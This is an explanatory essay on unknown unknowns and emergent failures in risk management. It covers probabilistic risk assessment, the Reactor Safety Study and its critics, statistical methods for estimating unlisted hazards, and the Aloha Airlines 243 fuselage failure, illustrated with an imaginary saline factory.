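# Unknown Unknowns in Risk Management: Why Risk-Based and Efficiency-Based Approaches Struggle with Emergent Failures

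## What unknown unknowns, probabilistic risk assessment and emergent failure mean

Risk management means deciding which possible harms to a system deserve attention and money. Engineers, insurers and regulators mostly do this by listing what could go wrong, estimating each item's likelihood and severity, and spending first where the product of the two is largest. An unknown unknown is a hazard missing from the list because nobody who drew it up thought of it. Safety specialists disagree about how much of the damage in accidents comes from such hazards and whether a better list would help.

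An imaginary factory fills bags of sterile saline for hospitals. Its managers keep a risk register, a table of everything they think could stop production, with a likelihood, cost and countermeasure for each of its 140 entries. Outside auditors have compared it with the industry's standard list and found nothing missing. In March, the hygiene team switches to a cheaper cleaning fluid after a month's trial on the filling line. In April, the fire-safety team installs gas detectors in the same hall and tests them over a weekend, while the line is idle. When the cleaners start work on Monday, vapour from the new fluid trips the detectors, which shut down the line. The crew must clean the line after any unexpected stop before restarting it, and doing so trips the detectors again. Engineers spend six days looking for a gas leak. The company had cut its finished stock from three weeks' supply to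 two days' the year before, so hospitals are running short by Wednesday.

### Five kinds of hazard

The same factory supplies an example of each of the terms that the dispute turns on.

| Term | Meaning | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk | The assessors have listed the hazard and have good evidence on its likelihood and cost | The main pump fails about once in four years, going by the maintenance log |
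| Known unknown | The assessors have listed the question and know that they lack the answer | Nobody has measured how long the factory's well would last in a drought |
| Underappreciated risk | The assessors have listed the hazard but put its likelihood or severity far too low | Managers rate a day-long power cut as a once-in-a-century event; the district has had three in twenty years |
| Unknown unknown | The assessors have not thought of the hazard, so it appears nowhere in their analysis | The cleaning fluid trips the gas detectors |
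| Unknown known | Somebody knows of the hazard, but the knowledge does not reach, or does not move, the people who decide | A night-shift fitter has seen the roof drain back up in heavy rain, and told only a supervisor who has since left |

One hazard can fit two of these descriptions. Suppose a technician at the detector company had once seen the same fluid trip the same model in a dairy. The technician would have known about the hazard even though the factory's assessors had not thought of it. "Unknown" always means unknown to particular people at a particular date, so a count of past surprises depends on whether the person counting considers only what the assessors knew or what anybody knew.

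The distinction matters in practice because existing knowledge is easier to obtain than knowledge nobody has yet. In *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, Judge, Elahi and colleagues reviewed case studies of failures in complex systems and concluded that in many of them the decision-makers did not know, or failed to act on, information that other people held. They worked backwards from failures and warn that hindsight can distort such cases, so the finding can't be much more precise than "many". Amanda Simpson, an aerospace consultant writing in Aerospace America, gives two familiar examples. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, people had raised concerns about the cold that morning, but the information went unused. In 1999, the Mars Climate Orbiter failed to reach orbit around Mars after people assumed that every team was using the same units and missed a conversion.

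### Where the terms came from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated two meanings of "risk". He kept the word for what people can measure and called what they cannot measure "uncertainty". He wanted to explain why real firms keep making profits and losses when, under perfect competition, prices should fall until they just cover costs. Measurable risk cannot explain this, since a firm can plan for it. A known chance of loss, Knight wrote, is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". A glassworks that breaks one bottle in a hundred, for example, includes the breakage in its price.

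In the same year, John Maynard Keynes approached the measurement of probability through logic. In *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, he treated probability as a degree of rational belief and asked whether every such degree has a number. Earlier writers had supposed so, and Jeremy Bentham had proposed a scale on which witnesses could mark how certain they were. Keynes said he would "limit, not extend" this doctrine. Broad (1922), reviewing the book, explained that on Keynes's view probabilities fall into separate series, that people can directly compare only those in the same series, and that even within one series there may be no consistent way to assign numbers. A belief without a number can still guide a decision. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities let people reason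 as if they held a range, such as between one in ten and one in a thousand.

Both arguments are mainly about a missing number. An unknown unknown is a worse problem because the event itself is missing from the analysis, and nobody can assign a probability to something they haven't thought of. This difference became important from the mid-1950s, when, according to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Ignorance in Engineering Systems Design* (Oehmen and Kwakkel, 2022), statisticians began to question Knight's sharp distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so an analyst can assign one to an event that has never happened. That makes many of Knight's uncertainties calculable, but it doesn't help with the cleaning fluid, because nobody at the factory had any beliefs about it. Oehmen and Kwakkel keep Knight's two levels and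 add a third, ignorance, which means not knowing what one does not know.

Practice has changed less than the vocabulary. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, collected about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate. They too treat ignorance as a separate condition, because an analyst in that position can give neither a probability nor a plausible range, while many available techniques assume the analyst knows at least something.

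"Unknown unknown" had appeared occasionally in print since 1950, but it became a working term among American weapons builders. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of new weapons into "the known unknowns, and the unknown unknowns", and by August 1969 the industry's abbreviation, "unk-unks", had appeared in a *Fortune* headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the OSD Historical Office's official history of Pentagon weapons buying in the 1960s, contains the fullest early statement of the idea. Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, who took part in a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association, argued that contractors can foresee some technical problems and estimate their cost fairly precisely, but cannot estimate the cost of "unanticipated unknowns" at all. On the C-5A transport aircraft, for instance, steel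 brakes proved inadequate and engineers had to develop beryllium ones. Drake added that the error from one bad estimate tends to grow as a project goes on, and that every project the association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision during engineering development.

Drake was not a neutral witness, because contractors were working under fixed-price contracts and an overrun is easier to forgive if nobody could have foreseen it. The same history describes the Mark II, an electronics system for the F-111 built by Autonetics, a division of Drake's employer. Its estimated cost rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. William George, an analyst in the Pentagon comptroller's office, reviewed the usual causes of overruns and found major unexpected problems conspicuously absent. He thought that both Autonetics and the Air Force had been unrealistic about the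 final cost, and suspected that Autonetics knew what it was getting into. The Mark II overrun therefore looks more like an underappreciated risk than an unknown unknown, even though it came from the industry that popularised the term.

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that no direct link existed. Rumsfeld answered by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and said that the last tend to be the difficult ones. Another reporter asked whether the Iraqi link was itself an unknown unknown, but he declined to say. A questioner then objected that the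 original question was about evidence he knew of, not the unknowable.

Rumsfeld got the idea from engineers. He wrote in *Known and Unknown* that he first heard a variant of it from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. He recalled that some intelligence briefers had treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened. The idea is a sound warning about missing evidence, but it is easy to misuse, as the reporters at Rumsfeld's briefing noticed, because "there may be something we have not thought of" is true of every question and doesn't help settle any of them.

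Rumsfeld's 2002 list did not include unknown knowns. Others added this fourth category but defined it in different ways. The social scientist Steve Rayner, whom Simpson quotes, meant things that people will not admit they know. Simpson includes an experienced engineer's half-conscious judgement that a design "feels wrong". The definition in the table is the most useful for studying accidents, because an investigator can look for the person who knew.

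### Managing by risk and managing by efficiency

A risk-based approach sets priorities by the estimated probability and consequence of listed scenarios. Its most developed form is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list accident scenarios, estimate the probability and consequence of each, and add up the results. A scenario together with its probability and consequence is called a "triplet". The arithmetic goes back to 1711, when Abraham de Moivre defined the risk of losing a sum of money as the sum multiplied by the probability of losing it.

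The factory's managers might calculate the expected yearly loss from each risk. A pump failure costs £40,000 and happens once in four years, so it contributes £10,000 a year. A warehouse fire would cost £20 million and has a one in 500 chance of happening each year, so it contributes £40,000. A day-long power cut costs £500,000, and the managers assume it happens once a century, so it contributes £5,000. Money therefore goes to sprinklers first and to a backup generator last. If the managers had used the district's actual record of three cuts in twenty years, the power cut would have contributed £75,000 and ranked first. The cleaning fluid isn't listed, so it adds nothing to the total, just as if an analyst had judged it impossible.

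An efficiency-based approach seeks the most output for a given cost under expected conditions, and treats unused capacity as waste. Cutting the factory's stock from three weeks to two days was an efficiency decision. Safety writers call such reserves slack, meaning capacity, time, stock or money that normal operation does not need. Just-in-time firms hold little stock by design and rely on deliveries arriving when they need them. The container ship Ever Given threw their supply chains into chaos when it got stuck in the Suez Canal, an event that Judge and colleagues list among recent disruptions.

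An organisation can follow both approaches at once, though one sounds cautious and the other lean, and the two can reinforce each other. For example, the factory might own a second filling line, which it keeps idle in case the first breaks down. The risk team makes the first line far more reliable. This lowers the breakdown risk on the register, which was the only recorded reason for keeping the spare, so the efficiency team sells it. Each team has acted correctly by its own figures. But if the second line stood in another hall, it would also have kept saline flowing while engineers searched for a gas leak that did not exist. Nobody had recorded that benefit, because the register had no row for such an event.

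### Emergent failure

An emergent failure arises from interactions between parts, so examining each part separately does not reveal it. The cleaning fluid passed its trial in a hall without detectors, and the detectors passed theirs in a hall without cleaners. The restart rule was also sensible, and production stopped only because all three were combined.

Engineers writing about accidents call a failure emergent when it can't be seen by examining each part separately. Philosophers sometimes use the word for properties that no knowledge of the parts could ever explain. The factory's failure is emergent only in the first sense, because once its engineers find the cause, they can explain it with a quick sketch.

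Such combinations arise as real systems change. Judge and colleagues describe a lightning strike in August 2019 that led to a power cut for more than a million users in England and disrupted railways, hospitals, water supplies and airports. Two major power stations shut down, and many small generators on the local networks disconnected. The combined loss from the small generators may have been larger than that from the two stations. Over the previous decade, Britain had added a lot of small-scale generation to a grid whose software and operating practices suited a few large plants.

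Emergent failures and unknown unknowns are different, although writers often treat them as the same. Analysts can foresee some interactions and list them as risks, such as electric trains' dependence on the grid. They can also be surprised by a single part, without any significant interaction, as they were by the C-5A's steel brakes. Critics of risk assessment therefore have to show, rather than assume, that interactions are especially hard to foresee.

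### The critique and the reply

The case against relying on risk-based and efficiency-based management comes down to four claims.

1. The list is incomplete. Assessors can estimate and treat only the hazards they have thought of, and some serious hazards will not be among them.
2. The calculations can be wrong. Even for a hazard on the list, the tests, data or models behind the estimate may mislead, and the people relying on it may have no way of telling.
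3. Interactions outrun the list. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, so nobody can examine every combination, and some of the dangerous ones will go unexamined.
4. Efficiency removes what would have absorbed the surprise. Stock, spare capacity and time protect against hazards that nobody has named, and cost-cutters remove them because no named hazard justifies the expense.

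Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. The first is almost undeniable, since nobody can prove a list complete, and the main disagreement is about how much harm the missing entries do. The second concerns underappreciated risks, so an accident that results from a bad estimate does not support the first. The third predicts that the missing entries will mostly be combinations, which might be false even if the lists are badly incomplete. The fourth requires some surprise, but the source could be either an unlisted hazard or a listed one that somebody had badly underrated.

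Risk analysts answer that a competent assessment comes with stated limits, can include an entry for "other", and is used alongside safety margins and backup systems that protect against hazards nobody has identified. They add that an organisation with a limited budget has to rank dangers somehow, and that without explicit estimates it will rank them by guesses nobody can check.

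## How a probabilistic risk assessment treats the scenarios nobody has listed

The entry for "other" is risk analysts' most direct answer to the criticism that their lists are incomplete. Judging it requires some understanding of how an assessment produces numbers for the named entries.

### From a power cut to a total

Analysts begin with initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, an earthquake or a power cut. For each one they draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and forks wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Each path through the tree is one scenario. To estimate the chance of failure at a fork, they draw a fault tree, which runs backward from that failure to the smaller faults that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for all paths that end in the same harm.

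Suppose the saline factory buys a backup generator after all. The initiating event is a day-long power cut, which happens 0.15 times a year according to the district's records. The fault tree for "the generator supplies no power" has three branches, any of which is enough. The engine may not start (1%), the changeover switch may stick (0.75%), or both fuel pumps may fail. Each pump fails 5% of the time, so if they fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time. The three branches add up to 2%, so the factory loses all power 0.003 times a year. The last fork is whether engineers restore power before the two days' stock runs out. If they fail one time in ten, hospitals run short by this route about once in 3,300 years. The analysts repeat the exercise for pump failures, fires and everything else on the list, and add the results.

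The figure for the pumps is only as good as the word "independently". One tank of dirty fuel could stop both.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave this procedure its standard definition. The risk, they wrote, is the whole set of triplets, with s for the scenario, p for its probability and x for its consequence:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the usual shorthand, "probability times consequence". The factory's warehouse fire has an expected cost of £40,000 a year, the same as a £40,000 pump failure that happened every year, but only the fire could close the firm. They preferred to draw a curve showing the probability of losing at least a given amount, for each size of loss. Their fuller version also allows for doubt about the probabilities themselves, by replacing the single figure p with a curve that shows how strongly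 the evidence supports each possible frequency. Their treatment of "other" relies on this version.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The model case is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400. It estimated the probability and consequences of serious accidents at American nuclear power stations, above all of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats until it liquefies. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the study built up the probability from the failure rates of valves, pumps and people, and critics attacked the result harshly. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes it as the first assessment of its kind and recounts that Hanauer, one of the officials who had to be persuaded, had wondered whether anyone should attempt it "till we really know how".

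In 1977 the Commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some had criticised the study, some had defended it and some had taken no part in the argument. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they judged the method sound and recommended that the Commission use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. It allowed for an error of a factor of five, which the reviewers thought too small, though they could not say by how much.

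One calculation shows how much freedom the authors had in estimating the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, the chance was one in a trillion. If one rod failure in every hundred made the other two fail as well, it was one in a million. The authors took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

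The industry's reply accepted part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the danger by a factor of 12, but had made its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The Commission went further and announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk, as quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

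Lewis and colleagues made two criticisms of the study's completeness. First, they did not believe that fires, earthquakes and accidents set off by people, all of which the study had listed, mattered as little as it concluded. In this report's terms, those are possible underappreciated risks. Second, they criticized the list itself. A large plant has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome, so analysts have to select a set small enough to study. The reviewers called full completeness "conceptually impossible" and asked instead for a demonstration "with reasonable assurance" that the omitted paths contribute little. Analysts would therefore have to estimate the contribution of paths they had not studied.

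### Giving "other" a number

Kaplan and Garrick thought a probabilistic risk assessment could account for scenarios nobody has listed. They imagined a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who would never trust any analysis because the true list of scenarios is infinite, and they conceded that the critic had a good point about the method. Their remedy was to add a category, s(N+1), for every scenario not already listed, which makes the list complete by definition. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but they argued that it turns "what about the things you have not thought of?" into a question about how frequently such things happen, which evidence can help answer.

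One piece of evidence is always to hand. No scenario in the category has ever happened, or the analysts would have listed it. Kaplan and Garrick proposed to feed this fact into Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, exactly as they would for a turbine failure. The analyst starts with a prior, a curve showing how plausible each frequency f seems beforehand. The analyst then multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed record if f were the true frequency. If accidents of the unlisted kind arrive at random at a steady rate f, the probability of seeing none in T years is exp(−fT), so

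revised belief in f ∝ prior belief in f × exp(−fT)

Even without a prior, the likelihood of a clean record of T years, exp(−fT), puts an upper limit on the frequency f. The likelihood falls to 0.05 when fT ≈ 3. If the true frequency were above 3/T, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so analysts treat 3/T as a 95% upper bound. An analyst whose prior favours no frequency over any other gets the same bound from Bayes' theorem.

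The bound 3/T falls slowly as T, the operating time without an unlisted accident, grows. To show that such accidents are rarer than one in 20,000 per reactor per year, an assessor needs about 60,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without any. The Reactor Safety Study had extended its results to 100 reactors, which would need six centuries to supply that record, and modifying them during that time would weaken the evidence. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, which supports a bound of one in 100. Adding 2,000 reactor-years of naval experience, whose relevance the reviewers doubted, would have lowered the bound to about one in 770. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

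With a shorter record, the estimated rate of unlisted accidents depends mainly on the prior. Two analysts might both use exponential priors, one with a mean of one unlisted accident in 100 years and the other with a mean of one in 100,000 years. Even if they see the same clean record and apply Bayes' theorem correctly, their estimates will differ widely.

| Trouble-free reactor-years | Estimate of the analyst who began at 1 in 100 a year | Estimate of the analyst who began at 1 in 100,000 a year |
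|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100,300 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 60,100 | 1 in 160,000 |

After 300 reactor-years, their estimates still differ by a factor of 250. The evidence has hardly changed the optimist's estimate, which mostly reflects what the optimist believed at the start.

Kaplan and Garrick's calculation also leaves the triplet incomplete, because it gives a frequency for s(N+1) but no consequence. It is hard to see what consequence one could assign to a category that includes everything from a six-day stoppage to a core melt.

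### Why the record is always clean

A more basic difficulty is that the "other" category has a clean record because of how analysts classify events. Each time an unlisted scenario occurs, they give it its own category, and the count for "other" returns to zero.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes such a surprise. On 18 December 1995 an electrical fault shut down Unit 1 of the South Texas Project, a nuclear power station, and 3 of its 57 control rods stopped about six steps (less than three inches) short of the bottom of the core. Operators had tested the rods successfully after the last refuelling. Investigators found that previously used fuel assemblies were becoming prone to buckling, a problem nobody had known about in reactors of that type. The rods still had enough margin for the reactor to shut down safely. An assessor in 1994 would have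 included this failure under "other", but by 1996 an assessor could list it by name and would again record no events under "other".

An imaginary plant shows how large the resulting error can be. It has 1,000 hazards, each striking on average once in 1,000 years, so it has about one accident a year. The assessors start with an empty list and add each hazard the first time it strikes. After a century they have listed about 95. The other 905 have never struck, so the assessors apply the 3/T rule and conclude that unlisted hazards cause at most 0.03 accidents a year. The true figure is 0.905, about thirty times their upper bound. The rule would have been valid if they had fixed the category in advance, but they removed each hazard once it struck, so the hazards that remained were certain to have no accidents on record.

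Better records would fix this particular fault. If assessors keep dated copies of the list and compare each accident with the version in force the day before, they can count the accidents that were not on it. Kaplan and Garrick's use of Bayes' theorem then works as it would for any other category, because the number of past events is no longer always zero.

Statisticians have another way to estimate what has not yet turned up, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. Suppose the saline factory has logged 25 stoppages in twenty years: twelve label jams, five pump failures, three power cuts, and five stoppages that each had a cause seen only once, including the cleaning fluid. Five out of 25 gives a 20%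 chance that the next stoppage will have a cause new to the factory. At the factory's usual rate of stoppages, a new cause would appear about once every four years. The method uses causes seen only once because they came close to not being seen at all, so a log with many of them is probably still missing many similar ones. The method also gives the right answer, about 90%, at the imaginary plant, where about 90 of the first 100 accidents would be the only ones of their kind.

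The estimate, however, assumes that events occur independently and that the hazards and their rates stay the same. It also depends on how finely the analyst sorts events, since splitting "power cut" by cause would produce more kinds of event seen only once and so raise the estimate. "New" here means not seen before, even if someone has thought of it. The warehouse fire would count as new although it has been on the register for years, so estimating unlisted hazards again requires the dated lists. The method also needs events to count, so it cannot be used on a record of no core melts. Regulators do hold large files of minor failures, such as the American database of incident reports that Wortman and Kee mention, and an analyst could use them to estimate how often new kinds of minor failure appear. Extending that estimate to catastrophes would require the further assumption that new kinds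 of catastrophe appear in proportion to new kinds of minor failure.

### Shackle's objection

Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, points out that the English economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a "residual hypothesis", covering everything the decision-maker has not imagined, decades before Kaplan and Garrick added theirs. Shackle denied that anyone could justify a probability for it, and called the belief that a residual alone solves the problem an "insidious fallacy".

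Part of the objection is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, so an analyst has to decide in advance how much to set aside for the unimagined ones. If that amount proves too small when new possibilities appear, the analyst must lower the probabilities of the outcomes already named, despite having learned nothing new about them. Derbyshire illustrates a related problem with someone who believes an urn holds only red and black balls, then draws a yellow one. Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability from zero, so this person has to start again with a new list of colours.

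Neither point seriously weakens a reactor assessment that includes a residual category. The yellow ball would have fallen under "other", which had a probability above zero, although Bayes' theorem gives no rule for dividing that probability between yellow and colours still unseen. The reduction in the probabilities of named outcomes also mostly disappears, because the rows of an assessment are yearly rates. If engineers discover a new way for rods to stick, they add its rate to the total and leave the rate for burst pipes unchanged, and the probability of a year with no accident falls.

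Shackle's stronger argument is that people create some new possibilities by acting, sometimes on the risk analysis itself, while others existed all along but went unnoticed. In the saline factory, for example, nothing in the hall could have tripped the detectors until one team changed the fluid and another installed the detectors. When decisions keep changing what can happen, the past rate of surprises is a poor guide, which undermines Good-Turing as well as Kaplan and Garrick.

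Shackle proposed replacing probability with "potential surprise". The decision-maker rates how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred, for example on a scale from zero to ten. The ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a newly imagined outcome can be added without changing the others. However, the scale measures a state of mind and has no link to how often things happen. A manager who can afford either sprinklers or a generator could use it to judge whether a fire or a power cut would be more surprising, but would still have to guess how much each purchase is worth.

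Wortman and Kee reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They regard probability as the only workable theory of uncertainty, and use it to argue that nobody can calculate when an undiscovered failure will first appear, because the information needed does not yet exist. They say an assessment that leaves out such failures will always be too optimistic. Their argument is convincing for any particular undiscovered failure but weaker for the whole class, because analysts can count how often such failures appeared in the past and use that rate as an estimate if the future resembles the past.

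Kaplan and Garrick answered such doubts by arguing that where data are scarce, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." They have a point, because leaving "other" without a figure amounts to setting its risk at zero, as with the cleaning fluid. This is a reason to include a figure, but it does not show which figure is right, and the honest choice is often an upper bound. Lewis and colleagues similarly advised analysts with too little data to state bounds and the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" anything further.

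### What people put under "other"

If the result depends on the prior, it matters what priors people hold. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on this in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how they showed students a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two further groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

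A person who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The experimenters calculated that share from the answers of people who had seen the full tree.

| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
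| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students mostly gave the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43% in the group that did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches. In a second study, seeing a shortened tree also led people to give lower overall estimates of how often cars fail to start.

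Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive as the students, but in their data the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for students with the same shortened tree. In a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but still did not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the main one was availability, the tendency to judge things likely when they come easily to mind. A missing branch does not come to mind, so people give it little weight.

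The experiment has limits as evidence about unknown unknowns. The groups of mechanics were very small. The "needed" share comes from other people's guesses, not garage records, so the experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy. Most drivers have also heard of ignition trouble, so the participants were overlooking things they knew. Still, people seem unlikely to allow more generously for hazards they have never heard of than for a flat battery. A residual figure based on expert judgement is probably too low, and updating it with Bayes' theorem will do little to correct it until the record is very long.

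### What the defenders say

Kaplan and Garrick accepted that every analysis is incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. The alternatives, including doing nothing, also carry risks, and any analysis of those risks will be incomplete in the same way, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one option over another. The history of coal supports their argument. Slovic and colleagues note that people had long known about mining accidents but were slow to discover what acid rain does to ecosystems. Lewis and colleagues similarly wanted the government to commission risk assessments of other ways of generating electricity.

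The argument shows that every option has a residual category of unlisted scenarios, but not that these categories are the same size. By Kaplan and Garrick's own arithmetic, the upper bound falls as experience accumulates, so a new technology should have a larger allowance for surprises than one that has operated for a century. A critic who worries more about unknown hazards in the newer option is therefore applying their method correctly.

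Nearly four decades later, by contrast, Garrick (2018) said in a conference address, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, that incompleteness is the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, but that fuller assessments are possible and "we just choose not to do them". He said that regulations do not require them and that too many managers think complying with regulations is enough. If he were responsible for a $10 billion nuclear plant, he would want to know about contaminated land, several reactors failing together, sabotage, and accidents during which roads, power and communications are also down, and he would want a model of how operators might recover. He said that Unit 1 at Fukushima lost its means of removing heat in 2011 because people had not fully understood how the logic controlling its valves would behave in degraded conditions.

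Garrick had worked in risk assessment for sixty years and was arguing for more of it, but his examples are specific, and building the trees does sometimes reveal hazards. Work on the Reactor Safety Study revealed that the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one of the two reactors examined was a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid flow only one way. By the time Lewis and colleagues reported, engineers had dealt with the problem in the reactors where it applied.

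Garrick's list, though, includes only things Garrick could name. A fuller assessment would add hazards that analysts had left out to save time or money, and might uncover a few that nobody had considered. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, sets a standard for deliberate omissions. The list should be as complete as present knowledge allows, and managers who mean to ignore a rare but grave event should make that decision explicitly. The saline factory's managers could meet this standard for a drought by writing down why they had never measured the well, but they could not have met it for the cleaning fluid because they never decided to ignore it.

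## How a calculation can fail because its tests or models are wrong

Analysts can list a hazard, test for it and calculate its likelihood by an accepted method, and still get a badly wrong number because they believed something false about the system. A longer list would not help with this kind of hazard, called an underappreciated risk, because it is already on the list. Writers on this problem most closely discuss a case in which engineers fully expected an aircraft's skin to crack.

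### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 carrying 95 people had just reached 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the cabin. Everyone else survived, and the pilots landed on Maui.

Every flight pressurizes and depressurizes an airliner's cabin, which slowly fatigues the aluminium skin. Boeing's engineers thought this was tolerable because they believed that cracks would grow slowly enough for routine inspections to find them, and that the skin would tear safely if inspectors missed one. They had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, bordered by reinforcing strips called tear straps. They expected a growing crack to turn when it met a strap, so that a single panel would flap open and let the air out, making the damage obvious. The design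 also allowed for a crack 40 inches long.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes the tests behind these beliefs. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights the aircraft was designed for, without producing a major crack. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 60% of the number in the test.

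The test fuselage was new, properly made and dry, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had been exposed to salt air throughout its service, and had a manufacturing fault. On early 737s, Boeing glued and riveted the overlapping edges of the skin panels, relying on the glue to carry the load. The glue had to be kept at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before use, and it often bonded badly. According to *Boeing 737-200*, a case history by the FAA, the American regulator, moisture crept into the gaps, corrosion widened them, and the load passed from the glue to the rivets. Stress concentrated at the knife edges of the rivet holes, starting small cracks at many neighbouring holes. These cracks were hard to see and lay in a row, so they could join up almost at once into a crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps did not stop.

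Boeing had later retested an old airframe too, but a well-bonded one that had not flown in Hawaii.

The belief that the skin would tear safely also made the mistake harder to discover. A programme of extra inspections for ageing airliners, due to cover the 737 by November 1985, left out the thin fuselage skin because any serious damage there would supposedly be obvious.

### Could anyone have known?

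Downer calls Aloha 243 an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a false belief that was well founded by the standards of its time. The NTSB, which officially investigated the accident, instead concluded in *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* that the probable cause was the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the separated joints and fatigue damage.

Much evidence supports the investigators. The FAA records that corrosion in the joints was first found in 1970, that Boeing redesigned the joint in 1972, and that from 1974 it advised airlines to look for cracks there. By 1987 inspectors had found cracks at four of the joints. Boeing recommended checking all of them, but the FAA required checks of only two, which did not include the joint that failed. Boeing had also warned Aloha that its most heavily used 737s had deteriorated. A passenger boarding Flight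 243 saw a crack in the skin but told nobody. In 1981 a 737 had broken up over Taiwan because of corrosion in its lower fuselage, so there was already reason to doubt that a damaged 737 would always tear safely.

Much of this was an unknown known. People knew the joints corroded and cracked but did not understand that small cracks could link up and defeat the tear straps. After the accident, reports of cracks came in from across the 737 fleet, so Aloha's poor maintenance cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a careful inspection of the right joint could have saved the aircraft even if no one had corrected the theory. Aloha 243 is therefore a good example of a misleading test but a weaker one of an unavoidable accident. Downer expects some readers to disagree about the case and says he uses it to illustrate his argument, which does not depend on it.

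### Why a reasonable test can mislead

Downer (2019) makes the general argument most clearly in a later chapter, *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. A safety test has to resemble the real world in every way that matters, apart from the danger. But an unlimited number of things might matter, and a test can include only some of them, so engineers have to judge which are relevant. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. For instance, to test whether a jet engine can swallow a bird, engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but they still argue about the species, number and speed.

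Judgements about what a test should include usually rest on the same theory that the test is supposed to check. Boeing's engineers believed that the number of flights determined how a fuselage aged, so they tested it by simulating flights and left out the effects of salt, time and bad glue. Repeating the test a hundred times would have made them more confident without showing them how a fuselage would age in Hawaii.

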